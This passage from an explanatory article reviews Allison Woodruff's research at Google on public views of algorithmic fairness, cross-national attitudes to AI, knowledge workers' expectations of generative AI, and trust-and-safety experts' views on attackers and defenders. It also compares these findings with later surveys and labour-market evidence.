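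The evidence for the increase is thinner, consisting of one quotation from the participant who had complained about loan ads. When the interviewer mentioned that Google no longer accepted ads for payday loans (short-term, high-interest loans), the participant was pleased and felt more confident about letting a son use the search engine. Google's policy had dealt with this person's own complaint, so the reaction is not a good guide to how other users would respond.

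The paper makes three recommendations to companies. The first is to treat fairness as a value throughout product design, as many already treat privacy. This includes using diverse training data, telling designers about inequalities in their systems, and testing products with a wide range of people. The advice on training data comes from the researchers, since participants had barely mentioned it.

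The second recommendation is to design user studies that allow for different views and include people from marginalized groups. Participants' opinions changed with the details of a scenario and with whose position they were considering. The researchers therefore warn that questions asked without context may give misleading answers, which is a reason to prefer long workshops to short surveys.

They also advise companies to develop solutions with community groups and advocates, who have experience speaking for many people and thinking about effects on society. Their examples are Airbnb's work on racism among its users, Facebook's response to criticism of ads aimed at ethnic groups, and Google's policy on payday loans.

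All three rest on the argument that fairness is good business. The paper compares its approach with *Green to Gold*, a 2006 book by Daniel Esty and Andrew Winston, which argued that companies could profit from protecting the environment. Companies already had ethical, legal and public-image reasons to make their algorithms fair. Woodruff and colleagues add users' trust as another reason, and think fairer products would probably increase trust and engagement measurably.

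Woodruff made this argument in her own name in January 2018 at Enigma, a USENIX conference on security and privacy. In the abstract of her talk, *Public Perception of Algorithmic Fairness* (Woodruff, 2018), she first mentions important benefits to society and individuals, then argues that improving fairness "can also enhance user trust".

The argument is useful to someone inside a company who has to persuade managers, but the workshops did not test it, because nobody measured whether participants used a product more or less after learning about a bias. It is easier to say that a company has lost one's trust than to give up a search engine one uses every day. Woodruff's 2014 privacy study had already found that general attitudes were weak predictors of even hypothetical choices.

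People may also mind an unfair system less when it favours them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, describes an American study from 2020 in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favour. They did so even when the researchers had described it as biased against a particular group. The workshops could not detect this effect because they recruited only people whom an unfair system was likely to disadvantage.

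The study's findings suggest another weakness in the argument. If trust depends on what users notice and object to, a company has a commercial reason to remove offensive search suggestions but much less reason to correct a two-point gap in who sees a job ad, since participants thought such gaps were harmless. Laws and outside audits may therefore matter more for hidden biases than for visible ones.

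Google also had an interest in the result. Three of the four authors had Google affiliations, and participants knew that the company was involved. Being in a Google building may have made some of them more polite about its products, or more inclined to talk about Google than about other companies. Participants still criticized Google directly in many of the quoted remarks. The paper discloses the setting but does not discuss it as a limitation.

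### Human and algorithmic decisions

Most participants trusted people more than algorithms to make decisions. One was happy for a computer to sort information and make suggestions, but said that having it as the main decision-maker "would be scary".

Woodruff and colleagues noted that this seemed to conflict with a larger survey. Plane, Redmiles and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring User Perceptions of Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, asked 2,086 people about discriminatory ads, and 44% were moderately or very concerned. Respondents were more troubled when an ad was aimed directly at a racial group than when targeting by browsing habits had the same result, but it made no difference to them whether a human or an algorithm was responsible.

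Plane's master's thesis, *Reactions Regarding Online Discrimination and Ad Profiles* (2017), describes the survey. In the main version, respondents read about a fictional technology firm whose job ad appeared more often to people of one race. The researchers varied which race saw the ad more often, how the ad was targeted, which company made the targeting decision, and whether a person or an algorithm made it. Each respondent read one scenario and rated how serious the problem was.

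The two results can be reconciled because survey respondents judged how bad an act of discrimination was after it had happened, whereas workshop participants were discussing who should make decisions. Someone can distrust computers as decision-makers and still think that a racially targeted job ad is equally wrong whether a person or an algorithm placed it. The survey respondents also never had to choose between a human and an algorithm.

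The workshops probably also encouraged a preference for humans. Participants had spent hours discussing cases in which software went wrong, and many believed employees could easily do the same work by hand. Woodruff and colleagues suggested that the difference might have several causes, including the different populations, and called for more research.

Later experiments have compared people and algorithms more directly. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) found that people judged an identical assessment less fair when they believed an algorithm had made it. The quality of the decision could not explain this difference, so the finding supports the workshop participants' preference.

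Research on employment has found similar results. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants in total. Algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness and trust, and made employers less attractive to applicants. The size of the effect depended partly on how much of the decision the algorithm made.

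The preference is weaker among consumers in general and may be disappearing. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded less favourably to AI by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small effect. The effect was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years.

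Much of the variation seems to depend on the task. MIT's Sloan School of Management describes a separate analysis of more than 160 studies that compared preferences for AI and humans. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than a person and the task did not require attention to the individual, as in forecasting a product's sales. The workshop participants were discussing cases where a system judged them as members of a group, so their preference for humans is what one would expect from this analysis.

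Biały and colleagues likewise found that attitudes to automated decisions depend heavily on the subject and type of decision. Across many fields, people wanted humans to remain accountable and in control, though this mattered less for routine or mechanical tasks. The workshop finding has therefore held up fairly well for decisions about individuals, especially at work, but not as a general rule about humans and computers.

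The finding that algorithmic unfairness was unfamiliar is probably the most dated. Talukdar and Salmani (2026), in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, surveyed 100 students at a university in Calgary, and 89% agreed that AI can be biased. Only about 16% were comfortable with its use in hiring. The students were mostly young men, many of them probably studying computing or mathematics, so the survey is weak evidence of what a line cook in Oakland would know today. But the students had heard of the problem without attending a five-hour workshop, and few trusted AI with important decisions.

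Some recent evidence also supports the link between fairness and trust. The professionals interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described marginalized communities as especially sceptical of AI systems. Their accounts are second-hand, whereas Woodruff and her colleagues had asked members of such communities directly.

### Later work on fairness

In 2019 Woodruff wrote "10 things you should know about algorithmic fairness", an introduction to the subject for *Interactions*, the ACM's magazine on HCI. The same year she co-wrote "Putting Fairness Principles into Practice", led by Alex Beutel of Google. It describes how a team measured and reduced unfairness in a working product's classifier, a program that sorts items into categories.

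She later helped study the people who produce training data, a source of bias that the workshop participants had rarely mentioned. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025) draws on interviews with and observations of freelancers and outsourcing employees who collect and label images for computer vision. Clients often expect these workers to be neutral, but the workers' backgrounds influence how they apply categories such as race or gender, and instructions that don't account for this can introduce social biases into the data.

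## What the public and professionals expect of AI

In the fairness workshops, 44 people in one part of California gave their views on algorithms. Woodruff's later studies covered broader questions about AI, and the first included 10,005 people on six continents.

### A survey in eight countries

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a survey that Google and the market research firm Ipsos ran in July 2019. Seven of the eight authors, including Woodruff, worked at Google. Most earlier surveys had covered Western, English-speaking countries, so the team added Brazil, India, Nigeria and South Korea. The questionnaire did not define AI. In a pilot with 1,300 Americans, adding a definition had made little difference to later answers.

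Respondents who had heard of AI said whether they thought it would be good or bad for society in the long term. All respondents described, in their own words, the feelings that the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. Professional coders labelled these descriptions, and the researchers sorted the labels into four groups. One answer could belong to several groups, so "fear and excited at the same time" counted as both worrying and exciting.

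| Country | Mostly good | Mostly bad | Depends what happens | Exciting | Useful | Worrying | Futuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 18% | 14% | 43% | 17% | 9% | 31% | 22% |
| Canada | 20% | 15% | 39% | 14% | 9% | 33% | 21% |
| United States | 21% | 17% | 40% | 15% | 7% | 30% | 19% |
| South Korea | 23% | 8% | 60% | 6% | 19% | 14% | 38% |
| France | 18% | 14% | 42% | 10% | 11% | 31% | 20% |
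| Brazil | 38% | 7% | 41% | 23% | 14% | 21% | 34% |
| India | 51% | 8% | 26% | 36% | 18% | 9% | 24% |
| Nigeria | 37% | 4% | 48% | 25% | 11% | 11% | 19% |

In the five richer countries, 18% to 23% expected AI to be mostly good, compared with 37% to 51% in Brazil, India and Nigeria. Even in the richer countries, slightly more people expected good than bad. The most common answer everywhere except India was that AI could go either way, depending on what happened. Across all eight countries, 41% gave this answer, and only about 1% thought AI would have little effect.

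People's feelings about AI only partly matched their predictions about it. Of those who called AI exciting, 49% thought it would be mostly good for society, as did 13% of those who were worried.

Respondents also predicted what AI would do in their own country over the next ten years. They were most hopeful about health care, which 56% expected to improve and 12% expected to get worse. 52% expected to have less privacy, and 23% expected to have more. More job losses were expected by 53%, while 22% expected more new jobs. Biały and colleagues later cited the 53% as a global figure, but it comes from eight countries, where the share ranged from 39% to 76%.

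Large majorities wanted companies to be careful. Some 82% said it was very or extremely important for large technology companies to weigh the pros and cons before releasing new technologies, and 81% said the same of following a responsible process for AI products. The questions included no downsides to caution, such as a long wait for a useful product, so the answers do not show how much caution people would accept.

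The survey's main weakness is its use of online panels, groups of people who have agreed to answer surveys regularly. In countries where nearly everyone is online, a panel can resemble the population fairly well. In poorer countries, its members are more likely to live in cities. The Indian respondents were 70% male and had an average age of 30, while the Australians were evenly split by sex and averaged 43. Weighting the answers corrects some of this but cannot supply the views of people who are offline. Indian panelists are also known for giving answers they think will please. Kelley and colleagues warn against treating the results as representative, particularly in Brazil, India and Nigeria, and the contrast between richer and poorer countries depends on those three.

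The team repeated the exercise on a larger scale, surveying over 17,000 people in 15 countries for *Mixture of amazement at the potential of this technology* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2021), and again found four themes in how they felt about AI. *There will be less privacy, of course* (Kelley, Cornejo and colleagues, 2023) examined expectations about AI and privacy in ten countries. According to a summary in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!* (2023), about half of the roughly 10,000 respondents expected AI to reduce privacy, citing mass data collection, lack of consent and surveillance.

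The differences between regions have lasted. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to be excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans are more nervous. Attitudes also vary widely within Asia. In 2019, Indians were the most likely of the eight nationalities to call AI exciting and South Koreans the least likely.

It is harder to say whether the world has become more worried. Ipsos now finds almost equal numbers of people excited and nervous, with many feeling both. But it gives respondents those words, whereas the 2019 survey let them choose their own. Ipsos' yearly series is a better guide to the trend. In that series, 52% of people said AI products made them nervous in 2025, up two points from the year before, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The countries surveyed have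 changed over time, so even this trend is approximate. Pew Research Center's 25-country study, *How People Around the World View AI*, found more people concerned than excited.

Demand for caution has also persisted. *Public Perception of AI* (Seth, 2024) reports a ten-country survey, commissioned by the manufacturer 3M, in which 77% agreed that AI needs heavy regulation. China had the highest share, at 90%, and was also the country where most people saw AI as a tool for solving problems, so people can evidently want strict rules without disliking the technology.

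### What knowledge workers expected in 2023

The 2019 respondents were mostly imagining AI. By the summer of 2023, ChatGPT had been available for more than six months, and many office workers had tried it. In *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries*, Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues (2024) asked 54 knowledge workers, people who apply specialized training to non-routine problems, what generative AI would do to their fields. The participants worked in advertising, business communications, education, journalism, law, mental health care and software development.

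The team held one three-hour workshop per industry in July 2023, in Columbus, New York or Oakland. Participants first had a lesson on how generative AI works and what its risks are. Each then spent about ten minutes filling out a "change card" with an important change that might reach their industry in the next one to two years and how they felt about it. The group then discussed the cards. Later in the session, participants drafted policies for using AI at work.

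The change did not have to involve AI. This was a sensible design, because people asked only about AI are likely to say that it matters. The open card let participants rank AI against other changes. Mental health workers, for example, expected the wider legalization of psychedelics to transform their field.

Most participants expected generative AI to do menial work while people checked the results. They wanted to hand over release notes, routine emails, outlines and first drafts. A mental health worker who hated writing up notes said of getting help with them, "I would cry for joy." Participants did not want AI to make decisions, set strategy or replace human relationships.

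They also thought their industries already had ways to check its output. Senior lawyers review what junior ones write, software developers review each other's code, and companies have compliance staff who approve messages to customers. The lawyers knew why review mattered because they had heard of an attorney who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Woodruff and colleagues were less confident about human review. Earlier research had found that people miss many errors in a computer's output and often overrule it when it is right. Reviewers may also take the blame for failures they had neither the time nor the power to prevent. The paper suggests training people specifically to review AI output and having them attempt part of a task before they see the computer's answer.

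Participants expected job losses, but mainly in junior or repetitive roles such as help desk staff, legal assistants and product photographers. Few thought their own jobs were in danger, though one journalist feared having to change careers. Mental health workers expected the least change and software developers the most.

Participants often doubted the larger predictions in the news. In the law workshop, someone cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would take over 300 million jobs, and a colleague replied that this would mean laying off the whole United States. The bank's figure was for jobs at risk of automation worldwide, but news coverage had often left the geography unclear, so the lawyers were rejecting a claim the bank had not made.

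Participants were more troubled by trends that had begun before generative AI and that it might strengthen. The paper groups these into four forces.

Deskilling means that work needs less expertise, or that employers stop paying for expertise. A therapist with student loans complained that online services had brought about the "Uberfication" of mental health care, and feared chatbots would push it further. Some software workers who had entered the field through help desk jobs wondered how anyone else would get in if those jobs disappeared.

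In the paper, dehumanization means the loss of human qualities from work. A photojournalist enjoyed holding a camera, framing a picture and dealing with the person being photographed, and an image generator removes all three. The worry applies even if the generated picture is just as good.

Therapists worried about disconnection. They believed loneliness was already driving people to seek help and that talking to a chatbot could deepen it. Journalists saw disconnection in reporting done over video calls instead of on the spot. Participants also expected disinformation, the deliberate spread of falsehoods, to become cheaper to produce and harder to recognize.

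The workshops had only one group per industry, all in the United States, but their central expectation can be compared with what has happened since. The cards covered only the period up to mid-2025, so it is slightly harsh to test that expectation against evidence from 2026, though many participants also felt safe for the rest of their careers.

In software, AI now does skilled work, contrary to the idea that it would be confined to menial tasks. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) draws on a securities filing by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Its engineers increasingly direct and review code that Claude writes. An AI developer is hardly a typical employer, but at Anthropic, Claude does much of what used to be the skilled part of the job. People still review the code, as participants expected, and review has become a larger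 share of their work. The software group came closest to foreseeing this, since it thought AI might write code fit for release.

Evidence on junior jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, though total employment in those occupations had not visibly dropped. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests other causes (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI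 is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

Participants therefore look roughly right about employment so far. There has been no general collapse, and where AI has reduced employment, it has probably mostly affected beginners. Participants were less accurate about how much skilled work AI would take on. That makes their question about career paths more pressing, because people must learn to judge code or a legal brief before they can review it.

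### Attackers and defenders online

The next study used the same method with people who work in trust and safety, the industry's name for protecting internet users from abuse through content moderation, platform rules and investigations. Between March 2024 and January 2025, the team held five workshops in Asia, Europe and North America with 43 experts from 15 countries. Each workshop covered one field: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*.

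The sessions lasted six hours, twice as long as those for knowledge workers. The researchers kept the change cards and added a discussion of attackers. They also asked each participant to write an optimistic story, set two years in the future, in which generative AI reduced harm in their field.

Experts in all five fields thought the technology helped both attackers and defenders. It let attackers produce harmful material faster, more cheaply, in more languages and with less skill. More people could become attackers as a result, and private individuals could become targets of abuse that had mostly affected celebrities. Several experts also feared a general loss of trust, in which a public figure could dismiss a genuine recording as a fake.

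Defenders hoped to use the same technology to sort reports, support investigations and moderate content in languages for which companies had few staff. It could also spare human moderators some of the worst images and guide victims through getting material removed. The experts also saw risks in these uses. Monitoring people for signs of extremism raises privacy and human rights questions. One expert on hate and harassment worried that executives would see software handling the obvious cases cheaply and dismiss the people who understood the difficult ones.

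The balance between the two sides differed by field. Child safety faced the greatest disruption, because its main tools recognize copies of known images and cannot handle large numbers of new ones. One expert there said reports sometimes grew by a couple of hundred per cent a year while resources did not grow. Scam specialists expected their arms race with scammers to speed up without a clear winner. Those working on elections thought generative AI might change relatively little, since false information was already plentiful and platforms were doing too little about it.

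These differences matter to safety teams because a tool that works against scams may do little for elections. Kelley and colleagues recommend many small trials, with specialists from each field judging the results. They also point out that safeguards on AI models can obstruct defenders, and they suggest special access for groups such as child protection teams, which can't use a model that refuses every request involving children.

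The hopes for defence are weaker evidence than the fears about attack. Experts described attacks they had already seen, but much of the material on defence concerned early-stage tools, and the researchers had asked for happy endings. One participant's story, set in 2026, had the platforms joining forces, solving online toxicity and living "happily ever after". The paper, published in April 2026, concluded that attacks were far outpacing the available protections in most of the five fields.

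The workshops could not measure how many people such attacks harm. *Who Is At Risk?*, a separate study listed in Google Research's programme for the same conference (Google Research, 2026), examines how common digital attacks are in the United States. Kelley co-wrote it without Woodruff.

### Present and distant harms

Some of the online-safety experts complained that distant threats received too much attention and urgent problems too little. An expert on hate and harassment objected to the time and money spent on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and on what companies would build over the next ten years. The expert said instead, "Let's solve the problems that we have today." An expert on violent extremism thought discussions of AI were too speculative, but admitted to speculating too.

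The complaint fairly describes their own budgets, but it conflates two kinds of spending. The first expert was objecting to the pursuit of AGI, which is different from research into its dangers and often has different supporters. The second, who wanted more attention to the present, still used a change card to warn that the field was unprepared for a future weapons threat.

Researchers concerned with extreme risks do not accept that the two subjects are separate. Seth summarizes a consensus paper in the journal *Science* whose list of such risks includes large-scale social harm, injustice, criminal misuse and an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. The first three are close to what the online-safety experts deal with every day. The last would have to be prevented, because nobody could undo it. People working on child safety already face a smaller version of this need to act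 early, and are struggling partly because their systems were built for earlier threats. None of this settles how to divide a limited budget, which the workshops did not ask participants to decide.

Woodruff co-authored these studies, so their positions on AI risk and governance cannot be attributed to her alone. Her own 2018 talk at Enigma was about fairness.
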